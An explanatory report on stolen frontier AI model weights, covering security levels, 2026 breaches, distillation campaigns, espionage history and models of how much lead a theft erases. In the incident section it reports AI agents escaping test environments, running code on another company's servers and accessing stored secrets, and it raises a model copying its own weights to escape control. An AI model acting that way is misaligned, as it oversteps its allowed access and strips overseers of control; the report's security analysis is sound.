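# Strategic consequences of the theft of frontier AI model weights

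## What are model weights, and have any been stolen from a leading lab?

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that encode what an AI model can do. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars to produce that file, but copying it costs almost nothing and the copy works as well as the original. Governments and AI companies therefore worry about the theft of weights in particular, beyond ordinary industrial espionage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that adversaries who stole weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage". The worry centres on frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability at the time.

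### How a model gets its weights

Today's leading models are neural networks, made of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds the results and a constant of its own (the bias), and applies a fixed function f to the sum. With three inputs, its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b). The formula is simple, and nearly all of the model's ability lies in the values of the weights and biases, of which a large model has many billions. A 2024 report on weight security by RAND, an American research organisation, supplies much of the field's vocabulary and counts the biases as weights too.

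Training finds those values. The model makes a guess about an example, such as the next word in a text. An algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This process repeats across an immense body of text, images or other data. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A later phase, post-training, adapts the model to particular uses and teaches it to refuse some requests. "Compute" usually means the chips and chip-time that training uses.

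Inference means running the finished model to answer a user's question, and the weights stay fixed throughout. Each use costs very little compared with training. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those figures are old, and newer "reasoning" models use far more compute per answer, but the gap is still enormous. It makes stolen weights valuable because a thief can run the model without paying to train it.

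RAND estimates that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes, roughly what a household backup disk holds. It says this size helps defenders because large transfers are easier to notice and block.

### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls. Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface and see only the outputs. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with R1 and Meta did with Llama 4. Nobody can recall the copies after that, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

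Theft is therefore a concern only for closed models. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models on prominent benchmarks.

### Four things that can leak

People often use "model theft" loosely to cover quite different losses. Weights are the finished product. Few employees need to read the whole weights file, because most can do their work through software that lets them use the model without copying it. This makes weights easier to guard than the other things a thief could take from a lab, which is partly why RAND chose to study them.

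Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how used to build the model, including its architecture (the layout of the network before training begins). They take up little space and can leave a building "in the mind of an engineer", as RAND puts it. Many researchers also need to know them to do their jobs.

Training data is even harder to keep exclusive, because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from suppliers who can also sell it to others.

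Selling access to a model means giving customers its outputs. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The technique is common and useful. DeepSeek, for example, improved smaller models by training them on reasoning written by R1. Owners of closed models object when a competitor collects their models' answers in violation of their terms. Even then, the competitor does not obtain the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights and imitates the teacher with varying success.

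### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each with all the abilities of the classes below it. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which class of attacker a system can probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Who they typically are |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones who attack at random |
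| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | Individual professionals; capable groups making a modest effort |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

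The levels towards the bottom of the table are much harder to reach. RAND's example systems have two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL5 also requires keeping weights on a network cut off from the outside world, except when the model is serving users. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

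The scale is more reliable at its lower levels than at SL4 and SL5, which are informed guesses about what would work. RAND built it from interviews with 32 experts in government, the security industry and AI companies. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed almost completely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

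As of 2026, nobody appears to have published an outside assessment that places named companies on RAND's scale. The closest is a looser judgement by Bengio and colleagues, who found that security varies across the industry and may not hold against sophisticated attackers. Some developers commit to protecting weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is RAND's definition of SL3. Others have made no public security commitments. These commitments show at most that the more careful labs are aiming for about SL3, not that they have reached it. Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and they expect some remedies, such as securing hardware supply chains and buildings, to take years.

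### The public record up to December 2026

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No theft from a leading lab appears to have been publicly confirmed as of 5 December 2026.

In 2024, RAND knew of one leading model whose weights had leaked irretrievably and a second whose weights arguably had. One of Meta's language models appeared online in March 2023, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. In both cases, the company had already given copies to outsiders, so nobody had to break into a lab.

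The closest thing to a weight theft in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. Intruders broke in twice in October. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company found the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (secrets are passwords and digital keys) for a limited set of accounts. A Chinese account, 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. 杨 reports that the intruders wanted access credentials so they could resell the use of other people's models, and Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) also describes a criminal group seeking money, so the weights were probably not the target. Fireworks is not a frontier developer.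 Greig notes that one affected customer, the software company Notion, used it to serve open-weight models, so the unfinished models may well have been adaptations of models that anyone can download.

The known 2026 incidents at the leading labs exposed code, credentials and unreleased products. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Anthropic accidentally left nearly 2,000 source code files exposed for about three hours. It also reports that unreleased OpenAI models, including GPT-5.5, briefly appeared in a product menu, where some subscribers tried them. This gave those subscribers access to the models' outputs but not their weights.

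In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI began a more deliberate intrusion. With help from Anthropic's Claude, they got into an OpenAI employee's account and eventually reached OpenAI's private code repositories. They reported what they found, and OpenAI fixed the flaws and paid them $6,500, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). A hostile intruder could have taken algorithmic insights without needing the weights.

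Also in July, OpenAI's own AI agents broke out of their testing environments and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and also penetrated OpenAI's systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The insiders on RAND's 2024 list were all people, but labs now have to count their own models among the possible intruders too.

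### Distillation in 2026

There is much stronger evidence of large-scale taking of model outputs than of weights. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used its Claude models to train their own. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Aesop Academy, 2026). By April, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were sharing intelligence on the problem through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had helped found.

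In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's advisory "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The US agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

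Some details in the advisory are unreliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. The entry for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. The labs also have a commercial interest in accusing these companies, which are their rivals. These problems do little to weaken the central claim, because the labs can see their own traffic and the agencies' account agrees with Anthropic's on the three companies that both name. Evidence that distillation happened does not, however, show how much it narrows the American lead.

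### Why undetected theft remains possible

Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so a theft can go unnoticed. The public learns of one only if the victim notices the intrusion, works out that weights were copied, and tells somebody. RAND points out that most of the advanced, persistent groups behind state-level intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even a victim that has caught an intruder may be slow to learn what was lost. 杨 reports that Fireworks had found no sign of leaked model data when it published its first notice on 9 October. It disclosed the loss of the unfinished models a month later.

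The lack of reported thefts is therefore stronger evidence against some kinds of theft than others. A criminal who sells weights or an activist who posts them reveals the theft, and the Meta leak came to light because the file was publicly available online. We can therefore be fairly confident that nobody has stolen a current frontier model and spread it widely. An intelligence agency that wanted a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none has succeeded.

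The distillation campaigns offer a little indirect evidence about whether weights have been stolen. A company with Claude's weights on its own servers would not need to collect Claude's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts, so the six companies probably did not have the weights of the models they were copying, at least at the time. A Chinese agency could still have had the weights and chosen not to share them.

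## What does a thief gain from weights, and what is still missing?

A thief with a model's weights can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change its behavior or improve it at some task. But the thief can learn little from the weights about how the developer produced them, and frontier models become outdated quickly. The value of a theft therefore depends a good deal on what else the thief already has or has taken.

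| Asset | What it saves the thief | What the thief still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The cost of training, including the failed attempts | Chips and software to run the model; a way to build the next one |
| Algorithmic insights | Experiments, and compute on every later model | Data, engineers, chips and a full training run |
| Training data | Collecting, buying and cleaning it | The training method and the training run |
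| Serving software | The engineering that makes a large model fast and cheap to run | A model worth serving |
| Staff knowledge | Trial and error, including fixes that nobody wrote down | Whatever the recruit's colleagues knew, and everything physical |
| Compute | Buying or renting chips | A model, or the means to build one |

Compute is the odd one out, because nobody can copy a chip by copying a file.

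### Running weights without the developer's code

A weights file is unusable without a program that specifies how the layers fit together and which function each unit applies. Participants in an online forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, thought an engineer could infer much of the layout from the file alone, because such files usually list their blocks of numbers by size and often by name. One participant estimated that the remaining work would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas had gone into the architecture. That range is too wide to be much use, but the reasoning is sound, since a conventional model is much easier to reconstruct than an unusual one. The same participant recalled that Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, took a fair amount of effort to get working properly, even with a paper describing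 it and a working but faulty version to start from.

The participants also found the question a bit artificial. Anyone able to take the weights could probably take part of the code too, since a server that answers users needs both. For a capable state, then, missing code is more likely to delay the use of a stolen model than to prevent it.

To run a model well, a thief needs more than the weights. Developers have methods for storing weights in fewer digits, which saves memory, and for spreading the work across many chips. They also build "harnesses", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Without these, a thief's copy would be slower, more expensive to run and perhaps less capable.

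### What algorithmic insights add

After its report on weights, RAND published one on methods, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. Some of the insights it covers, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, concern the main phase of training. Others, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), are used after that phase. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. A third group makes finished models cheaper or better to run.

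Between 2012 and 2023, improvements in these methods halved the compute that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were two years out of date would be three halvings behind and would need about eight times as much compute to get the same result. A thief would usually save less than this, because researchers published many of the improvements for anyone to use.

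Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast the "immediate, deployable capability" that weights provide with the "generative advantage" of an insight. Someone who had stolen RLHF before its inventors published it would not have had a model to use, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards more useful. They would still have needed the chips, data and engineers to train one.

DeepSeek's spending gives a sense of how much computing power a thief would still need to train new models. The company reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Outside analysts have put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A stolen training recipe might have spared DeepSeek some of the trial runs, but the company would still have needed a great many chips.

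Insights also "resist centralization", as the RAND team puts it, because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Even the most valuable ones can be small, and workshop participants thought that something as important as the transformer could leak in a casual conversation.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, compares 1 kilobyte of useful secrets a month, about one paragraph of text, with 2 terabytes of weights. Dean calls this a difference of around a million times, but the figures differ by a factor of about two billion. The kilobyte is partly a matter of definition, since Dean counts a theft as successful if it gets a tenth of the most important 10 kilobytes from the past month. A thief might need much more to make an idea work. Dean's more telling estimate is that around 1,000 employees at a leading company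 could probably reproduce its secrets from memory.

Some writers conclude that the theft of insights is a bigger worry than the theft of weights. Situational Awareness' 2024 essay *Lock Down the Labs* concedes that the theft of GPT-4's weights might not matter much, but warns that labs are already developing the secrets behind much more powerful systems. This is persuasive if the thief is a rival developer that trains frontier models itself, but much less so if the thief is a government or criminal group that could run a model without being able to build one.

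### Seven possible motives

Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which he describes as hastily written, considers seven reasons someone might steal weights and rejects two of them.

Banerjee does not think a thief could make money by selling public access to the model. A state such as Russia lacks OpenAI's chips and economies of scale, so it would have to charge more for the same product. The thief's saving on training does not help, because OpenAI has already paid for training and can set its prices by running costs alone. He allows an exception for an unreleased model that offers better value than anything on sale, but he expects the victim would then release its own best model and win the customers back, although he wonders whether corporate bureaucracy would slow it down. A public service could also expose the theft, for example if the developer had trained the model to react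 to a secret passphrase and tried the phrase on the suspect service.

This seems right where thief and victim compete for the same customers. A thief might do better in a country where the victim does not sell its model, although it would still have to pay for chips. The criminals who broke into Fireworks AI in October apparently hoped to resell access to other people's models, but they would have used stolen credentials, so their victims would also have paid the running costs.

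Banerjee also doubts that weights alone would teach a thief much about AI research. He says they reveal the architecture "but not much else", unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief could simply ask the model about them. One of his readers doubted that developers do this, or that prompting would extract the secrets if they did, but thought the weights might reveal some of the training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them.

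Banerjee is probably right about the recipe, since the final weights don't show which data the developer threw out or which experiments failed. But he underrates how much a stolen model could help its new owner build other models. With the weights, the six Chinese companies accused of distilling American models could have distilled them privately, without usage limits, and with access to any reasoning that the developers hide from customers.

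The five motives Banerjee accepts vary considerably in strength. Misuse is open to the most thieves, because they can fine-tune away a model's safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development without being good at AI research. He thinks early access to an unreleased model is most valuable when the model can speed up the thief's own AI research, so this motive applies to fewer thieves.

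He suggests that another state might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, but doubts they would be worth that much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The same doubt applies to most of the list, because a thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best one that is free to download. Bengio and colleagues put that gap at less than a year in February 2026.

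Activists might publish stolen weights on principle. Banerjee thinks this very unlikely, and expects states to avoid publishing them because being caught would harm their diplomatic relations. The thief might also be the model itself, copying its weights to computers where nobody monitors it. Little of this accounting of a thief's gains applies in that case, because the model would be copying itself to escape its developer's control, not to get a better model than it could download.

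### What earlier thefts of technology achieved

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known historical example of a stolen design not being enough. Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 typewritten pages on the American and British work, according to a Soviet estimate cited by Ord (2022). Ord reports that common estimates of the time saved are one to two years. According to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, Gordon Dean, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave the same range in 1950 for the spying of the physicist Klaus Fuchs alone. These are educated guesses. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, points out that the saving is hard to quantify because the Soviets did not entirely trust the material and redid the work themselves.

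Sometimes a single fact saved a lot of effort. In 1940, Soviet physicists thought a reactor would need enriched uranium, because they had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator (the material that slows neutrons). In 1943, spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors that used natural uranium. The Soviet physicists reconsidered the problem and almost immediately found the better arrangement, with the uranium spaced out in a lattice. Similarly, AI researchers who learn that an algorithmic approach works may be able to fill in the rest themselves.

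Most of the American effort was much harder to steal. Ord reports that 80% of the spending went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the material for the bombs, while 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed them, and another 4% to other research and development. The Soviets had to build their own plants and find their own uranium. In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project in some way by 1951, about half of them mining or prospecting. Although the first Soviet bomb followed the American plutonium design, the Soviets had to shut their first production reactor for a year, and they tested the bomb in August 1949 after aiming for 1947. Holloway adds that the Soviets already had a strong community of physicists who could use the intelligence and could have built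 a bomb without it, though more slowly.

Stolen research can also mislead, because a thief who takes unfinished work gets the victim's mistakes and may miss the later correction. Fuchs passed early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb to the Soviet Union, including a design that did not work. The Americans found a workable design in 1951, but Soviet designers kept trying to make a version of the old one work until early 1954, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*.

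Copying weapons has probably become harder since then. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that rising complexity has cancelled out imitators' former savings. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. China has had much more trouble matching American stealth fighters, even in an age of cyber-espionage. Gilli and Gilli explain in War on the Rocks that any one of a huge number of small faults can ruin an aircraft. Its software runs to millions of lines, and a rate of 5.9 defects per thousand lines would mean thousands of defects.

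Espionage can still be useful. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributes China's better weapons to improved manufacturing at home combined with foreign technology, some of it stolen. This fits reasonably well with the previous account, because stolen designs are most useful to a country that can already build something similar.

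The best numbers come from East Germany. Its secret police, the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that their informants in the West sent back. It recorded 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. In a working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used each item's keywords to match it to one or more of 16 industries. They then measured each industry's total factor productivity, the output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, in both East and West Germany. They tested whether the productivity gap between the two narrowed after more stolen information came in, controlling for the original gap and for patents, which stood in for each side's own research.

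The estimated effect could be too high if the Stasi spied hardest for industries that were about to improve anyway. To check, the economists reran the analysis using only informants who were already in place at the beginning, and again using cases where informants abruptly stopped reporting. The estimated effect was somewhat larger both times.

The published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), estimates that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. A small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and industries already closer to the West German level gained the most. The working paper put the 1989 productivity gap in electronics at 416% and estimated that it would have been 562% without the spying. So two decades of intensive spying substantially helped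 East German productivity but still left it far behind West Germany's. The spying also seems to have displaced some of East Germany's own research.

### Why a copied model is different

Soviet physicists, Chinese aircraft engineers and East German factories still had to make the things whose secrets they had acquired, but someone who steals weights does not have to train the model. The copy is identical to the original, so it has none of the small manufacturing faults that ruin a copied fighter. In the atomic project, spies could take blueprints but could not carry off plutonium in quantity. Stealing weights is closer to stealing the plutonium, because it gives the thief the output of the most expensive stage.

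The historical estimates are therefore a fair guide to the theft of insights, which somebody still has to turn into a model, but a poor guide to the theft of weights. The one or two years that the Soviets are thought to have saved is not a good estimate of how much time a thief would save by stealing a model.

Who gains from a theft also depends on whether weights or recipes are stolen. If the East German pattern holds for AI, stolen recipes would most help developers that are already nearly level with the frontier, as the leading Chinese labs are. A country with no such lab would get little from a recipe, but with enough chips and some competent engineers, it could run a stolen model about as well as anyone.

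The thief's own skill matters again once the victim releases a better model. The thief can fine-tune the old model, but without the training recipe and a large training run it will struggle to produce a true successor, and may have to steal again. Banerjee notes that a lab would probably tighten its security after a theft, so an attacker might get only one chance, although he would not be surprised if it got many.

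## How much of a developer's lead would a theft erase?

A theft can erase at most the lead the developer already has. In December 2026, the best public American models are between three and ten months ahead of the best Chinese and open-weight models, depending on who measures the gap and which skills they test. If a thief got a stolen model running two months after its developer finished it, the theft would erase between one and eight months of that lead. The thief would then start to fall behind again unless it could improve the model or steal the next one.

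### How big the gaps are

Many of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark compares models released years apart poorly, because newer models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch therefore estimates what a model of a given overall ability should score on each benchmark, which lets it compare models across a longer period. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Epoch reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

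Epoch AI measures the gap between the United States and China by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding the last date when the leading American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and about the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

The gap between open and closed models is similar, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI put it at four months on average between January and May 2026, using a lenient test. Epoch recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average rises to six months if the open model must have the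 higher score. Open models trailed by an average of eight points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, based on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first matched or beat its score. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was level with Claude Fable 5.1 and 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

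### Why the estimates disagree

Scores jump with each model release, so two models rarely have the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that an analyst can compare the follower with the next leading model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line. This choice can change the measured lag a lot. Raschka's 95-day lag for Kimi K3 is counted from 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, reports that K3 beat GPT-5.5 on another Artificial Analysis ranking and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting from Fable 5, released in June, would cut the lag to about seven weeks. The Chamber's headline puts the gap at a couple of weeks.

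A lead of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 an ECI score of 166, eight points below Fable 5.2. If K3.1 Pro is level with Fable 5.1 on that index too, it is three months behind Fable 5.2 by the calendar, but the eight-point gap would take seven months to close at the usual rate of progress. The blogger thezvi, who remarked in *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now", put K3 at least four months behind, with six as his median guess.

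The size of the gap also depends on the test. The Decoder reports that K3 came first in a ranking of frontend coding based on people's preferences, ahead of Fable 5. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, it got about 39%, while some American models got close to 90%. The gap in hacking is similar. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2% for K3, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

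The gap looks smallest in popular votes. On Arena, where people vote between models' answers, Anthropic had 1,503 points in March and Alibaba had 1,449 (Stanford HAI, 2026). Under the Elo formula used in chess, that means voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 58% of the time. But these votes are not very sensitive to differences on hard tasks, which are the ones a state would probably steal a model for. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

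### The arithmetic of one theft

Suppose a follower is g months behind the leader, meaning that its best model is about as good as the leader's best was g months ago. If the follower steals a model from the leader and has it running d months after the leader finished it, the gap falls to d months, and the theft has erased g − d months.

The leader keeps working, though. If the thief makes a fraction r of the leader's progress each month, the gap grows by 1 − r every month. After x months it is

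d + (1 − r)x

If a follower is eight months behind (g = 8), gets the stolen model running after two months (d = 2), and then advances at half the leader's pace (r = 0.5), the theft erases six months of the lead. The gap then grows by half a month each month and returns to eight months after twelve months. In general, the old gap returns (g − d)/(1 − r) months after the follower gets the model running.

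The delay d covers everything between the end of training and the thief's first use of the model, including the theft itself and the work of getting the model to run. A thief who takes a model that has already been on sale for five months saves much less than one who takes it fresh from training. (The public gap also leaves out whatever lead the developer has in internal models.)

The result is very sensitive to r. The table keeps g = 8 and d = 2. Its last two columns show what happens if the thief steals the leader's newest model every six months.

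| Thief's pace (r) | Months until the gap is back to eight | Gap just before each new theft | Average gap with repeated theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no progress of its own) | 6 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 0.5 | 12 | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| 0.75 | 24 | 3.5 months | 2.75 months |
| 1 (same pace as the leader) | Never | 2 months | 2 months |

Nobody knows what r would be after a theft, and it probably would not be constant. Chinese developers' lag has been fairly stable, so they have recently been advancing at about the American pace (r = 1). Some of that speed surely comes from following. A developer several months behind can read about methods that already work and train on the outputs of the leader's models, but it has less to copy as it gets closer. Its pace might therefore drop after a theft and recover as the gap reopens.

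In a simple version of this, the gap grows at a rate proportional to how much of the old gap has yet to return. The gap after x months is then g − (g − d)e^(−kx), where k sets how fast it returns. If the thief starts at half the leader's pace, as in the example, k is 1/12. After a year the gap is 5.8 months, compared with eight under the straight-line formula, and after two years it is 7.2. One theft therefore helps for longer in this version, but the benefit still fades.

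### Stealing again and again

Each new theft resets the gap to the delay d. If the thief steals every T months and progresses at a fraction r of the developer's pace between thefts, the gap grows from d to d + (1 − r)T before each new theft, with an average of d + (1 − r)T/2. With a delay of two months, a thief that progresses at half the developer's pace and steals once a year is five months behind on average. So is a thief that makes no progress of its own but steals every six months. Frequent theft can thus make up for a weak research programme, and as thefts become more frequent, the average gap depends less on r and more on d.

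A second theft is useless until the leader has finished a better model, and it requires continued access, which a single discovery could end. A developer that can't prevent every theft can still protect much of its lead by making thefts rarer, or by catching them early enough that the thief gets only old models.

### Does a free model make theft pointless?

The value of a stolen model depends on how soon the thief could have had a substitute anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) addresses the related question of whom a lab delays by keeping a model closed. It assumes that an actor without the model gets an adequate substitute some other way at a constant rate of λ per year, so the chance that the actor still has none after t years is e^(−λt). At time t, a model stolen today is worth that fraction of its full value to the thief.

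In his baseline case, Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries get a substitute for a model at a rate of 0.95 a year, an average wait of just over a year. At that rate, a stolen model keeps 62% of its value after six months, 39% after a year and 15% after two years. The rate counts theft as one way of getting a substitute, so the value of a theft would last somewhat longer than these figures imply.

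The table gives a more direct estimate based on the measured gaps. It assumes that the thief's best alternative is an open-weight model and that the stolen model is running two months after the theft.

| Measurement | Open-weight lag | Months gained by theft |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 3 months | 1 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026, lenient test | 4 months | 2 |
| The same, stricter test | 6 months | 4 |
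| Barry, hacking skills | 6–7 months | 4–5 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 6–8 |

The last two rows give the main evidence against the idea that open weights have made theft unimportant. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on nine benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on eight with private questions. Epoch also thinks its own figure may be too low, because open-weight developers seem to tune their models more aggressively to public tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking, matched the scores closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

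This reply seems right about demanding work. Someone who wants a good coding assistant has almost no reason to steal one, since K3.1 Pro is free. Even some dangerous uses no longer require theft. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A state would gain much more from a stolen model if it wanted to break into harder targets or get help with advanced mathematics.

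How much a leading Chinese lab would gain from theft depends on how good its own best model is, and that model may be better than anything the lab has published. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the security expert Alex Stamos calls it "quite possible" that China has very good models in private. If so, theft would help such a lab less than the table suggests.

The supply of free models could also shrink. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes reports that Beijing is considering export controls on the weights of its labs' most advanced models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, the free alternative to a stolen model for a thief outside China would be something like Amazon Ergo, about six months behind. On Raschka's measure, a theft would then gain the thief about four months instead of one.

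### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A follower can also catch up without stealing anything. *Keeping up with the GPTs* looks at three ways to do so with less computing power than the leader. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A catch-up method narrows the lead only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

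Inventing better methods probably does not help a follower catch up, because experiments need compute and some inventions save more compute on larger training runs. Copying other labs' inventions is quicker than making them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release. But leaders copy followers too, and a follower's training run might take another three months, while the leader keeps improving its models.

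Distillation, which means training on the leader's answers, is the only one of the three methods that clearly favours the follower. DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from R1. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, against R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on a set of hard science questions, against R1's 71.5%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 33.8% on the science questions. Epoch's "weak" guess is that distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but doesn't eliminate it. Reasoning models also need a lot of their own trial-and-error training, which a stronger model's answers can't fully replace.

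Two American think tanks make larger claims. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that distillation makes Chinese developers "an even faster follower" and saves their scarce chips for other work. Its best evidence is the scale of the distillation. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic detected may have contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, while DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion for the stage of R1's training in which the model imitates good answers. Even a third of the total would be about eight to 21 times as much, though CNAS says it would be more "by orders of magnitude". The exchanges were also split unevenly among the companies, with MiniMax accounting for over 13 million.

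Mahmood (2026) goes further in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, written for the America First Policy Institute, and suggests that without distillation the American lead "might be far larger than seven months". His main argument is that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025, which he thinks fits a regular cycle of distillation better than independent research. But we'd also expect a steady lag if Chinese labs copied published methods, or if their share of the world's compute stayed about the same. Epoch weakly favours the compute explanation.

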